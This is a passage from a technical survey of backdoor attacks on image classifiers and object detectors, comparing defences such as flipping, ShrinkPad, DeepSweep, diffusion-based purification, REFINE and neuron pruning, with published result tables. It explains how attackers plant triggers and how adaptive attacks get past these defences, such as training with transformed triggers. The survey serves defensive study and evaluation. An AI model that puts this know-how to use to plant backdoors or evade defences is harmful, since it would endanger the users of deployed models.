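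To get past adversarial retraining, the attacker trains the model adversarially while planting the backdoor. The victim's model then already withstands small disturbances, so further adversarial retraining has little left to change. Pang and colleagues report that this version, too, did significantly better than ordinary IMC. It may be easier to notice, however, because adversarial retraining lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points in the main tests. If the attacker's model loses a similar amount, a customer who expects 95% might reject it.

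Pang and colleagues didn't adapt an attack to fine-pruning, but Latent Backdoor and IMC already keep an ASR above 70% without any adaptation.

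## Flipping, shrinking and compressing the input

The down-upsampling that TrojanZoo tested shrinks the image and then enlarges it back to full size, so a patch in one corner stays there, slightly blurred. It left BadNets with an ASR of 91.1%. Transformations that move the patch can lower the ASR much more, at least against an attacker who hasn't prepared for them.

### Why moving a trigger can disable it

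Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, a 3 × 3-pixel black and grey square always in the same place. The ASR was 100% with the square in that place, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels in the test images.

The order of steps in preparing the training data probably explains this. They shifted the training images at random, a standard step that helps a model recognise a deer wherever it stands in the picture, but added the trigger after the shift. The square therefore always appeared in the same position, and the model was never trained to react to it elsewhere.

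The trigger's appearance also affects the attack success rate, though less predictably. The rate dropped sharply when Li and colleagues darkened the grey pixels, but didn't change when they brightened them.

A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so the defence has to move the whole image. Flipping mirrors it from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks it by a few pixels and pads it with black to its original size, placing the smaller image at a random position in the frame. ShrinkPad-4 reduces a 32 × 32 image to 28 × 28, which fits in the frame in 25 positions. Neither method needs clean data, and both take almost no time to run.

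The table shows the ASR in per cent for three attacks on two networks. The Blended trigger is a faint 3 × 3 square, mixed in at a weight of 0.2, rather than the usual overlay on the whole image. Li and colleagues exclude target-class images from the ASR, so it is close to zero when the trigger is disabled.

| Attack | Network | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
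| BadNets | VGG-19 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| BadNets | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Blended (small square) | VGG-19 | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Blended (small square) | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Label-consistent | VGG-19 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Label-consistent | ResNet-34 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |

Flipping fails completely against the label-consistent attack because the attack's trigger is symmetric, so the mirrored image contains the same trigger in the same place. ShrinkPad-4 works against all three attacks but reduces clean accuracy more, by 2.5 to 4.3 points compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for flipping.

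ShrinkPad-2 is weaker, probably because it often leaves the trigger near its old position. It can place the shrunken image in only nine positions. If these are equally likely, a patch in the corner stays exactly where it was 11% of the time and within one pixel in each direction 44% of the time. The ASRs for BadNets and Blended lie between these two figures. With ShrinkPad-4, the patch stays in its corner 4% of the time, yet the ASR is below 2%. The shrinking itself, which reduces the square from 3 pixels across to about 2.6, presumably helps lower the ASR.

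### Noise and colour shifts

Added noise and colour shifts leave the trigger in place and change only how it looks. Li and colleagues tested both on ResNet-34. TrojanZoo's randomised smoothing used only about half as much noise as the weakest setting here, so stronger noise might have done better. The results for BadNets suggest otherwise:

| Standard deviation of the noise (levels out of 255) | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
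|---|---|---|
| none | 94.1 | 100 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 100 |
| 10 | 79.8 | 100 |
| 15 | 58.1 | 100 |
| 20 | 36.4 | 100 |

At the strongest setting, the model misclassifies most clean images but still responds to the trigger every time. Averaging over noisy copies, as randomised smoothing does, might restore some clean accuracy but wouldn't disable the trigger.

The colour tests changed hue, contrast, brightness or saturation at random by up to 0.4 on the scale of a standard image library. The ASR of BadNets stayed at 100% throughout. The lowest ASR in the experiment was 92.6%, for the label-consistent attack under the largest brightness changes. Most of these shifts reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but hue changes reduced it by 5.6 to 7.3 points at the largest setting.

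### When the attacker trains with transformed triggers

Li and colleagues then strengthened the attacks by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. The trigger now appeared in many positions and at slightly different sizes, always with the target label, so the model learned to respond to it wherever it appeared.

They also transformed the clean training images. Otherwise the model might have learned to treat ShrinkPad's black border as a second trigger, and the border, rather than the original trigger, would have raised the ASR under the defence.

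Under flipping and ShrinkPad, the ASR of BadNets and Blended returned to 98.7–100%. The label-consistent attack reached 86.3–98.7%, but on VGG-19 its ASR without any defence fell from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the attack's small number of poisoned images, since a more varied trigger takes more examples to learn.

An attacker who wants a sticker to work on a real road has to allow for such variation anyway, because cameras capture the sticker from different distances and angles. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, printed triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary BadNets model classified none of the photographs shown in the paper as the target class, while the strengthened model classified all of them as the target class. These are only a few photographs, but they suggest that the attacks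 that flipping and ShrinkPad stop best are also the least likely to work in the physical world.

### DeepSweep: searching for a combination

Combining several transformations might work where one isn't enough. In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched 71 image transformations for a good combination. They tested each one on three trojan models and discarded it if clean accuracy fell to 70% or below on any of them. Of the rest, they kept the six with the lowest average ASR.

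Three of the six are variants of the median filter, a blur that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. This can erase a small patch completely. A 3 × 3 patch supplies at most 9 of the 25 values in a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, so if the patch is much brighter than its surroundings, the middle value comes from the background. The other three bend the image like a lens, shrink and pad it much as ShrinkPad does, or shift, rotate and scale it at random. The collection also included SHIELD, a method based on JPEG compression, but it was not among the final six.

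No single transformation was close to sufficient. The best, the random shift with rotation and scaling, reduced the average ASR from 98.8% to 58.3%. Applying all six to every incoming image left an ASR between 13.5% and 42.0%, and clean accuracy on PubFig, a set of celebrity faces, fell from 96.0% to 40.0%.

DeepSweep's final method therefore also changes the model, so it combines input transformation with model sanitisation. The defender fine-tunes the model for five epochs on 10,000 clean images altered by all six transformations, to make it robust to the distortion. Once the model is in use, each input goes through only three of the six: two median filters and the random shift.

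Qiu and colleagues compared it with flipping and ShrinkPad-4 on the three attacks from the search and five others, using 200 triggered images for each. The figures are ASRs in per cent, except in the last row.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-4 | DeepSweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN square, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| TrojanNN square, PubFig | 100.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
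| BadNets, GTSRB | 98.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| BadNets with a different target for each class, CIFAR-10 | 67.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| TrojanNN watermark, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| TrojanNN watermark, PubFig (search) | 100.0 | 38.5 | 99.5 | 1.0 |
| Optimised noise in one corner, CIFAR-10 (search) | 99.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 8.0 |
| Faint optimised noise, CIFAR-10 (search) | 98.5 | 96.5 | 73.5 | 18.0 |
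| Average ASR | 95.4 | 41.7 | 50.2 | 5.3 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.7 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 83.1 |

Flipping and ShrinkPad work well against the four ordinary patches and badly against almost everything else. A watermark across the whole image stays mostly intact after a small shift, which would explain why ShrinkPad does nothing against it.

The optimised noise's resistance to flipping is harder to explain, since one of the two triggers sits in a corner and flipping moves it. But Qiu and colleagues chose each noise trigger's target class by running a clean model on the trigger and using the class it predicted, "cat" for one and "deer" for the other. The noise may therefore contain features that a network associates with cats or deer in any position, much like the Narcissus trigger. Size alone doesn't make a trigger resistant. When Li and colleagues tested another kind of optimised noise that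 covers the whole image, flipping left an ASR of 0.7% or 3.6% and ShrinkPad-4 left 6.2% or 12.4%, depending on the network.

The table also doesn't make clear that flipping can greatly reduce clean accuracy when mirroring changes an object's class. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, flipping cut clean accuracy from 96.0% to 53.5%, presumably because a mirrored "turn right" sign means "turn left".

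Fine-tuning and input transformation both contribute to DeepSweep's result. On PubFig, fine-tuning alone reduced the watermark's ASR to zero but left the square's at 100%. However, the method needs a lot of clean data. PubFig has only 11,070 training images, so a defender with 10,000 clean ones could almost train a new model instead. Five of the attacks were not used in the search, but they use patches and watermarks like those in the other attacks tested. Qiu and colleagues don't expect the same combination to stop fundamentally different triggers.

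Qiu and colleagues expect the randomness in DeepSweep's transformations to make an adaptive attack difficult. Li and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because ShrinkPad also places the shrunken image at a random position, and an attacker who trained on random positions got past it. Qiu and colleagues didn't test such an attack on DeepSweep.

### BATT: a transformation as the trigger

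An attacker can also use a transformation as the trigger. In *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), rotating an image by 16 degrees or shifting it by six pixels activates the backdoor, with nothing added to the image. The rest of the training images have smaller random rotations or shifts and keep their true labels, so the model learns to ignore those changes. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the ASR was above 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The attack also worked on photographs of real traffic signs taken at the chosen angle.

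Xu and colleagues didn't test input transformation against BATT, but we can partly predict the results from BATT's design. Flipping turns a left rotation into a right one, so it might disable the backdoor. ShrinkPad doesn't change the angle. It changes a shift by only about two pixels either way, and Xu and colleagues found that values close to the chosen one can still give a fairly high ASR.

Randomly rotating or shifting images as a defence could do harm here. Some clean images would end up at or near the attacker's chosen angle, and the model might then assign them to the target class without any action by the attacker.

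### JPEG, blur and object detectors

Object detectors draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, which gives an attacker more kinds of output to corrupt. A backdoor can make a person vanish from the detector's output, relabel a bus or add objects that aren't there. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) presents an attack that can do all of these, with the attacker choosing the effect at the time of use. Its trigger is a small, faint patch tiled across the image so that every part contains a copy. A second network, trained together with the detector, generates the patch.

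They applied JPEG compression and two blurs to the triggered images. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine waves, and stores the fine ones less precisely. A defender hopes that the trigger depends on this fine detail and that detecting the objects doesn't. The ASRs below are percentages, and clean mAP (mean average precision) is a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects in clean images.

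| Measure | No defence | JPEG compression | Mean filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, all objects vanish | 97.5 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| ASR, one class vanishes | 86.2 | 87.4 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| ASR, all objects mislabelled | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| ASR, one class mislabelled | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| ASR, false objects appear | 88.8 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Clean mAP | 53.1 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 52.8 |

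None of the three helps, and both blurs raise the ASR for every effect. Part of the increase for vanishing objects may come from the blur itself, since an object that the detector misses for any reason could be counted as a successful attack.

These were mild treatments. JPEG compression lowered mAP by 0.1 points, so clean performance would drop noticeably only at a stronger compression than Lu and colleagues used. Stronger compression might also damage the trigger, but the figures don't show whether the trigger or clean performance would degrade first. In the noise experiment on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy degraded first.

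Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that a trigger's size can matter as much as its position. They tested Align, an older attack on object detectors, whose trigger had one fixed size during training. On Faster R-CNN, its ASR fell from 61.8% with a fixed-size trigger to 38.2% when the trigger's size varied with the object's. After training with triggers of random sizes, the ASR was about 62% with either kind of trigger.

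The BadDet+ attack adds a penalty during training whenever the detector confidently gives a triggered object its true class. The trigger is a coloured square scaled to the object. In tests on four traffic-sign detectors trained with the square at random positions, between 84% and 92% of the signs disappeared from the output when the square was again placed at random in the test images. A defence that shifts or shrinks the image would probably do little against BadDet+, because it changes the trigger in much the same way as this random placement and scaling, but these tests did not include a defence.

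### The limits of a fixed transformation

An attacker who prepares for ShrinkPad has an advantage over the defender. When Li and colleagues trained the attack on shrinking of up to four pixels, shrinking the image further reduced the ASR sharply, but greater shrinking also removes more detail from every clean image. The attacker can respond by training on a wider range of shrinking, which hardly affected the ASR for BadNets and Blended. Only the label-consistent attack, which had few poisoned images, became weaker.

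Flipping or ShrinkPad is still worth trying for a customer who can only send images to somebody else's model, provided that mirrored or slightly smaller images keep their meaning. Either method adds almost no computation and can disable a small patch trigger that was always in the same place during training. Neither offers much protection against a malicious trainer, who can choose a trigger that covers the whole image or apply these published transformations during training.

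## Rebuilding the input with a trained model

A defender who flips or shrinks an image has to leave most of it intact, because nothing repairs the damage afterwards. If a second network can restore what was lost, the defender can destroy more of the image. Manifold projection, the autoencoder method in TrojanZoo, was an early and not very effective version of this idea. Later methods use much stronger image generators that others have already trained on large image collections.

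### ZIP: damage the whole image, then restore it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images a little at a time. Starting from pure noise, it can produce a new, realistic picture. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, use one to repair an image that the defender has damaged on purpose. Their method, ZIP, has two steps:

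1. The defender applies a simple transformation to the incoming image. *BDFirewall* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, describes this as turning the image grey and blurring it by averaging neighbouring pixels.
2. The diffusion model generates a new image, using the damaged one as a guide so that the result keeps its content. The suspicious model then classifies the new image.

The defender trains nothing and needs neither clean examples nor the model's weights.

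ZIP treats every part of the image alike, so it can work against a trigger of any size in any position, but only if the trigger depends on colour or fine detail. Averaging largely cancels faint random noise, but it only softens the edges of a big solid patch, which the diffusion model may then restore as if it belonged to the scene. *BadToken* (2025) reports this problem with LLaVA, a model that describes images in words. ZIP weakened the attack, but patch triggers in particular were often restored well enough to activate the backdoor.

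### BDMAE: find the trigger and paint over it

*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) repaints only the suspicious parts of an image. Its method, BDMAE, uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The autoencoder divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares and can restore recognisable content even when three quarters of them are hidden.

The defender hides a random 75% of the squares, lets the autoencoder fill them in, and repeats this 25 times. Each square then gets two suspicion scores. The first is high if the restored square looks unlike the original, since the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce a sticker that has nothing to do with the rest of the picture. The second depends on the suspicious model's answers:

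$$S^{(l)}=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} m_k\,\mathbb 1[\hat y_k\neq \hat y]$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 for the squares hidden in trial $k$ and 0 for the others, $\hat y$ is the model's answer for the original image, and $\hat y_k$ is its answer for the restored one. A square scores highly if the answer often changes when that square is hidden.

The defender then refines each score over ten more rounds. In each round, the defender hides half of the most suspicious squares, preferring squares next to each other. If this changes the answer, the defender raises the hidden squares' scores by 0.05 and lowers those of the other half by 0.05. Otherwise, the defender does the reverse. Finally, the defender averages the two scores, repaints the squares above each of five thresholds, and blends the five results. If more than a quarter of the image would need repainting, the defender raises the thresholds.

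The two scores suit different triggers. A single-pixel trigger hardly changes how similar two squares look, but hiding it changes the model's answer. A larger trigger is harder to hide completely with random squares, but it stands out visually. Both scores assume that the trigger is confined to a small area, and Sun and colleagues list triggers that cover the whole image as a limitation. BDMAE is a borderline case of input transformation because, like Februus, it has to locate the trigger. Unlike Februus, it needs only the model's answers.

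On 500 CIFAR-10 images with small patches, BDMAE reduced the ASR from 99.0% to below 1%. DiffPure, a diffusion method designed to remove faint adversarial noise, left about 16%. BDMAE lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10, but on larger images from 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 59.0% with the smaller of two autoencoders and to 69.5% with the larger. The model classified more of the triggered images correctly, 67.9% with the smaller autoencoder and 73.9% with the larger. Presumably BDMAE repaints mostly the trigger when there is one, and otherwise the object itself.

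### The argument that stronger transformation costs accuracy

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *REFINE* that all such methods face the same trade-off. The defender doesn't know which features belong to the trigger and so has to alter them all. But the model's classes stay the same, so the model must still recognise a transformed image of a cat as a cat. The more of the original image the defender keeps to ensure this, the more of the trigger may remain.

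Increasing ShrinkPad's padding and BDMAE's masking against BadNets lowered both ASR and clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues found the same with blur. Against a trigger of one coloured pixel on CIFAR-10, a weak blur left ASR at 99.4% and clean accuracy at 92.0%. A strong blur reduced ASR to 3.5% and clean accuracy to 65.6%.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem:

$$\mathbb E\,\|F(x)-F(\tilde x)\|_2\ \le\ 2\alpha\sqrt K\; W_1(\mu,\tilde\mu)$$

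The function $F$ gives the model's probabilities for $K$ classes, and $\tilde x$ is the transformed version of image $x$. The distributions $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ describe the model's internal features before and after the transformation. The Wasserstein-1 distance, $W_1$, is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn $\mu$ into $\tilde\mu$. The factor $\alpha$ is the largest ratio of the probability density of $\tilde x$ given $x$ to its overall density. Chen and colleagues conclude that a transformation that hardly changes the features can hardly change the predictions, including those for triggered images.

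However, the inequality doesn't hold as printed. Suppose half of the images show cats and half show dogs, and the transformation replaces each cat with a random dog and each dog with a random cat. The distribution of images stays the same, so $W_1$ is zero, while $\alpha$ is 2. The right-hand side is therefore zero, yet a model that can tell cats from dogs changes its prediction for every image. Only the experiments support the trade-off, and they show it for one method at increasing strength. They don't rule out a better method that lowers the ASR further at the same clean accuracy.

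### REFINE: change the image and rename the classes

REFINE removes the requirement that a transformed picture of a cat still look like a cat. Its second part is a fixed random renaming of the model's output classes, in which no class keeps its name. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the defender reads the output "aeroplane" as "cat" and "automobile" as "deer". A cat picture must therefore become something that the suspect model classifies as an aeroplane.

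The first part, a U-Net, makes this change. A U-Net is an autoencoder with shortcuts that carry detail from its input to its output. The suspicious model's weights stay frozen while the defender trains the U-Net on clean images without labels, using the model's own original answers as labels. The training objective is

$$\min_\phi\ \underbrace{-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \bar y_i\cdot\log M\big(F(T_\phi(x_i))\big)}_{\mathcal L_{ce}}\ +\ \lambda\,\mathcal L_{sup}$$

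Here $T_\phi$ is the U-Net with weights $\phi$, $M$ is the renaming, $N$ is the number of images in a batch, and $\bar y_i$ is the model's original answer for image $x_i$, written as a list with 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The first term, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the renamed answer agrees with the original one. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a supervised contrastive loss:

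$$\mathcal L_{sup}=\sum_i\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde x_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde x_a/\tau)}$$

$P(i)$ contains the other images in the batch with the same label as image $i$, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when transformed images of one class resemble each other more than they resemble images of other classes.

The renaming stops the U-Net from doing well in training by copying each image almost unchanged, which would also preserve any trigger. Copying now gives the wrong answer for every image, so the U-Net has to build a new picture. Because it was trained only on clean images, it has not learned to preserve a trigger. The resulting pictures look meaningless to a person.

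### Seven attacks against four methods

Chen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on 50 ImageNet classes. One of the seven attacks, PhysicalBA, is BadNets trained with the random transformations that Li and colleagues used to get past ShrinkPad. Another, Adaptive-Patch, poisons only a few images and adds the trigger to others that keep their true labels, which makes triggered and clean images harder to tell apart inside the model. The table shows the residual ASR in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

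| Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| BadNets | 100.0 (91.2) | 13.4 (84.5) | 3.2 (89.5) | 19.1 (82.0) | 0.8 (90.4) |
| Blended | 100.0 (91.0) | 5.9 (84.0) | 84.8 (89.1) | 3.7 (81.5) | 1.7 (89.9) |
| WaNet | 100.0 (91.2) | 34.8 (84.5) | 99.9 (87.5) | 7.6 (81.8) | 1.0 (90.3) |
| PhysicalBA | 100.0 (93.8) | 13.7 (90.1) | 3.8 (93.1) | 25.2 (78.3) | 1.7 (90.8) |
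| BATT | 100.0 (92.5) | 100.0 (86.1) | 100.0 (91.7) | 98.9 (82.3) | 1.2 (90.5) |
| Label-consistent | 96.0 (92.1) | 9.6 (85.9) | 4.6 (90.2) | 90.1 (81.9) | 0.8 (91.0) |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.2 (91.3) | 9.3 (84.4) | 10.3 (89.1) | 78.5 (81.7) | 0.8 (90.3) |
| Average ASR | 99.0 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 1.1 |
| **ImageNet, 50 classes** | | | | | |
| BadNets | 99.6 (65.4) | 2.7 (61.4) | 3.5 (53.6) | 11.4 (59.1) | 1.8 (66.3) |
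| Blended | 98.9 (66.2) | 24.5 (59.8) | 96.1 (54.8) | 93.0 (59.3) | 1.1 (66.6) |
| WaNet | 98.8 (67.1) | 40.1 (59.4) | 94.8 (52.1) | 0.8 (57.9) | 1.4 (66.2) |
| PhysicalBA | 99.8 (71.6) | 56.7 (71.8) | 9.0 (58.4) | 17.6 (64.0) | 2.0 (67.1) |
| BATT | 100.0 (67.8) | 100.0 (70.4) | 100.0 (58.9) | 98.6 (65.9) | 2.7 (66.2) |
| Label-consistent | 81.0 (67.4) | 0.9 (61.5) | 10.7 (54.8) | 77.0 (60.2) | 0.0 (66.4) |
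| Adaptive-Patch | 93.2 (66.8) | 6.4 (62.4) | 69.4 (56.2) | 94.6 (61.3) | 1.5 (67.0) |
| Average ASR | 95.9 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 1.5 |

On average, ShrinkPad leaves less attack success than BDMAE or ZIP, although it needs no generative model. BDMAE fails on the overlay, the warp and the rotation, which break its assumptions because they affect the whole image. ZIP's results follow a less clear pattern. It removes the Blended trigger on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, and it fails against the label-consistent attack, whose trigger here is the same patch as in BadNets. BATT defeats all three methods, which fits its design, since none of them turns a rotated image upright.

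REFINE leaves an ASR below 3% in every row. On ImageNet, clean accuracy improves for only three of the seven attacks and falls by 4.5 points for PhysicalBA, although Chen and colleagues say that it improves on this dataset.

Because of the renaming, these ASRs can miss errors that the trigger causes. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane" and a trigger passes through the U-Net intact. The suspicious model outputs "aeroplane", which the defender reads as "cat". If the picture showed a ship, the final answer is wrong, but the ASR doesn't count it because "cat" isn't the target class.

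Chen and colleagues also trained the U-Net without the renaming, which left an ASR between 62.9% and 99.5% for six of the seven attacks. With the renaming, ASR was below 2% for all seven. Some of this drop might come from the renaming alone, but they don't report recovery accuracy, which would settle the question. However, a plot of the model's internal features for BadNets suggests that REFINE disables the trigger, because triggered and clean images of the same class fall in the same cluster.

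### Reconstructing the trigger first

A defender can try to work out what the trigger looks like and train a network to remove only the trigger. Chen and colleagues tested this with three methods of reconstructing the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the average residual ASR was 37.4% with Neural Cleanse, 19.5% with UNICORN and 31.5% with BTI-DBF. On ImageNet, the averages were 72.7%, 71.2% and 54.0%, respectively.

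The results depend on how well the method reconstructs the trigger. BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well and left an ASR of 5.6% on CIFAR-10. Its reconstruction of the Blended trigger looked quite different from the real one, and the ASR stayed at 61.5%. Such a method can also find a pattern that fools the model but isn't the attacker's trigger, and then learn to remove that pattern instead. But BTI-DBF reduced BATT's ASR to 4.8% on CIFAR-10 and 6.9% on ImageNet, where ShrinkPad, BDMAE and ZIP all failed.

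### An attacker who knows about REFINE

In the adaptive test, the attacker fine-tunes the trojan model together with a U-Net and their own random renaming of the classes, so that the defender's later training has little left to change. REFINE still reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.98% on CIFAR-10 and 1.09% on ImageNet. The attack also lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 9 points before any defence was applied. Chen and colleagues attribute REFINE's success to the defender's freedom to choose a different renaming. With ten classes, there are 1,334,961 renamings in which no class keeps its name.

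This attack was weak, however, because its objective has no term for triggers that work through the U-Net. It covers only triggers on the undefended model and the correct classification of clean images passed through the U-Net. Pang and colleagues' adaptive attack on manifold projection did include an equivalent of the missing term. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced attack might get past REFINE.

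### Is REFINE still an input transformation?

REFINE leaves the suspicious model's weights unchanged, but it has much in common with sanitisation. In practice, the defender builds a new classifier that uses the old one as a fixed component. Training the U-Net requires gradients from the model, which normally means having its weights, and the trained U-Net works only with that model and that renaming. Training took 37 minutes for a CIFAR-10 model, and processing 10,000 images then took 6.3 seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds each.

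REFINE also needs a lot of clean data. Against BadNets, clean accuracy was 91.2% when the defender had the whole CIFAR-10 training set without labels, but 83.9% with a fifth of it. With a tenth, or 5,000 images, REFINE lost 12 to 14 points of clean accuracy against the four attacks tested, although the ASR stayed below 3%. Even 5,000 images is twice the clean data that BackdoorBench gives most sanitisation methods.

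A defender with that much data may not need the suspicious model. Chen and colleagues adapted REFINE to a model that they could only query by first training a substitute on clean images to imitate the model's confidence scores. For six of the seven attacks, the substitute had an ASR between 1.1% and 4.3% before they applied REFINE, and its clean accuracy was within 1.5 points of the original's. The seventh attack, WaNet, still had an ASR of 99.8% on the substitute. REFINE then reduced the original model's ASR to below 4% for all seven attacks, but the defended model was less accurate on clean images than the substitute in every case. The defender would therefore have done better to use the substitute alone against every attack except WaNet.

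### Diffusion methods of 2026 and the re-tests

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) blurs the image as ZIP does but gives the generator more information for restoring it. A separate network first extracts visual features and a list of tags, such as "church" and "tower", from the unblurred image. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then rebuilds the picture from the blurred version, the features and the tags. The tags are useful because a small trigger rarely changes them much.

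The SemPurify experiments compare it with ShrinkPad, BDMAE, ZIP and two other diffusion methods, DataElixir and SampDetox. DataElixir tries to recognise triggered images and leaves those it considers clean unchanged. SampDetox, as *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes it, adds light noise everywhere and heavy noise where it suspects a visible trigger, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The experiments leave out REFINE because it needs clean data, which the defender in this setting does not have.

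Each cell below gives clean accuracy / ASR / recovery accuracy in per cent, averaged over BadNets, PhysicalBA, WaNet and two versions of Blended. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the times are for 256 × 256-pixel Imagenette images on an A100 GPU.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 65.3 / 21.9 / 43.5 | 51.4 / 8.5 / 44.7 | 77.8 / 20.3 / 58.5 | 0.005 |
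| BDMAE | 88.3 / 40.3 / 45.9 | 97.3 / 26.2 / 65.7 | 80.7 / 35.7 / 44.8 | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 75.7 / 2.7 / 71.7 | 81.3 / 6.8 / 75.3 | 81.3 / 6.6 / 78.8 | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 88.6 / 1.3 / 68.9 | 94.8 / 13.6 / 34.3 | 86.3 / 34.4 / 55.7 | 15.3 |
| SampDetox | 78.1 / 0.9 / 74.5 | 51.9 / 5.3 / 47.0 | 85.7 / 29.4 / 59.1 | 12.2 |
| SemPurify | 86.3 / 1.2 / 85.0 | 90.8 / 2.4 / 85.8 | 83.7 / 3.2 / 82.6 | 0.51 |

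SemPurify beats ZIP on all three measures and all three datasets, so a better generator can reduce the trade-off, though it doesn't eliminate it. When Yu and colleagues guided the restoration with tags but not features, the restored image kept less of the original. Against BadNets on Imagenette, this lowered the ASR from 0.99% to 0.16%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 83.2% to 68.8%.

Some of the other methods look different when judged by recovery accuracy as well as ASR. On GTSRB, DataElixir has a fairly low ASR of 13.6%, but the model classifies only a third of the triggered traffic signs correctly.

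Published results for the older methods differ widely. In *Lite-BD* (2026), which proposes a defence that needs less computation and combines several simple transformations, ZIP and SampDetox barely reduce the ASR of BadNets. The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method against BadNets | Chen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | *Lite-BD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 13.4 (84.5) | 2.9 (58.0) | 49.5 (69.9) |
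| ZIP | 19.1 (82.0) | 0.9 (82.6) | 100.0 (88.6) |
| SampDetox | – | 1.0 (77.5) | 98.8 (76.3) |

ZIP lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points in both *Lite-BD* and Yu and colleagues' test, so a milder blur does not obviously explain its failure in *Lite-BD*. The trigger may matter more. Yu and colleagues used a 2 × 2 pixel patch, which a blur erases more easily than the 3 × 3 patch in Chen and colleagues' test. They also followed the settings of the original ZIP experiments. All three comparisons come from researchers with a competing method.

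For PhysicalBA on CIFAR-10, the two tests of ShrinkPad differ just as much, with an ASR of 13.7% in Chen and colleagues' test and 91.1% in Yu and colleagues'. The higher figure is closer to what Li and colleagues found when they trained the attack on shrunken images.

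## Pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning the trojan model

A defender who has the model's weights can repair the model once instead of altering each incoming image. Fine-pruning, an early repair method, hardly lowered clean accuracy in TrojanZoo, but the Latent Backdoor and IMC attacks kept an ASR above 70%. Later methods either choose more carefully which neurons to remove or change the training used to repair the model. Some also simulate the unknown trigger so that the model can learn to ignore it.

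Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2023 and were first tested mainly on small images. Assumptions about the defender's resources have hardly changed since. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still assumes a small clean dataset, though it starts from evidence that such repairs can leave part of the backdoor in the model.

### Pruning the neurons that are easiest to disturb

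In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) disturbed a model's neurons instead of its inputs. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors near 1 and searched for the factors that caused the most errors on clean images. Trojan models made more errors than a clean model under disturbances of the same size, and most of their wrong answers were the target class, even though no image contained the trigger.

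An invented network with two neurons shows how this can happen. It classifies pictures as "cat" or "aeroplane", the attacker's target. Neuron A responds to cats' ears and neuron B to the trigger. Each neuron adds a bias to its weighted input and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A's bias is 0 and B's is −0.9. The cat score is 2 × A, and the aeroplane score is 5 × B. The table shows what happens to a picture of a cat.

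| Situation | Output of A | Output of B | Cat score | Aeroplane score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Picture with the trigger | 1.0 | 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Clean picture, weights and biases disturbed by 40% | 0.6 | 1.4 − 0.54 = 0.86 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| The same disturbance after pruning B | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
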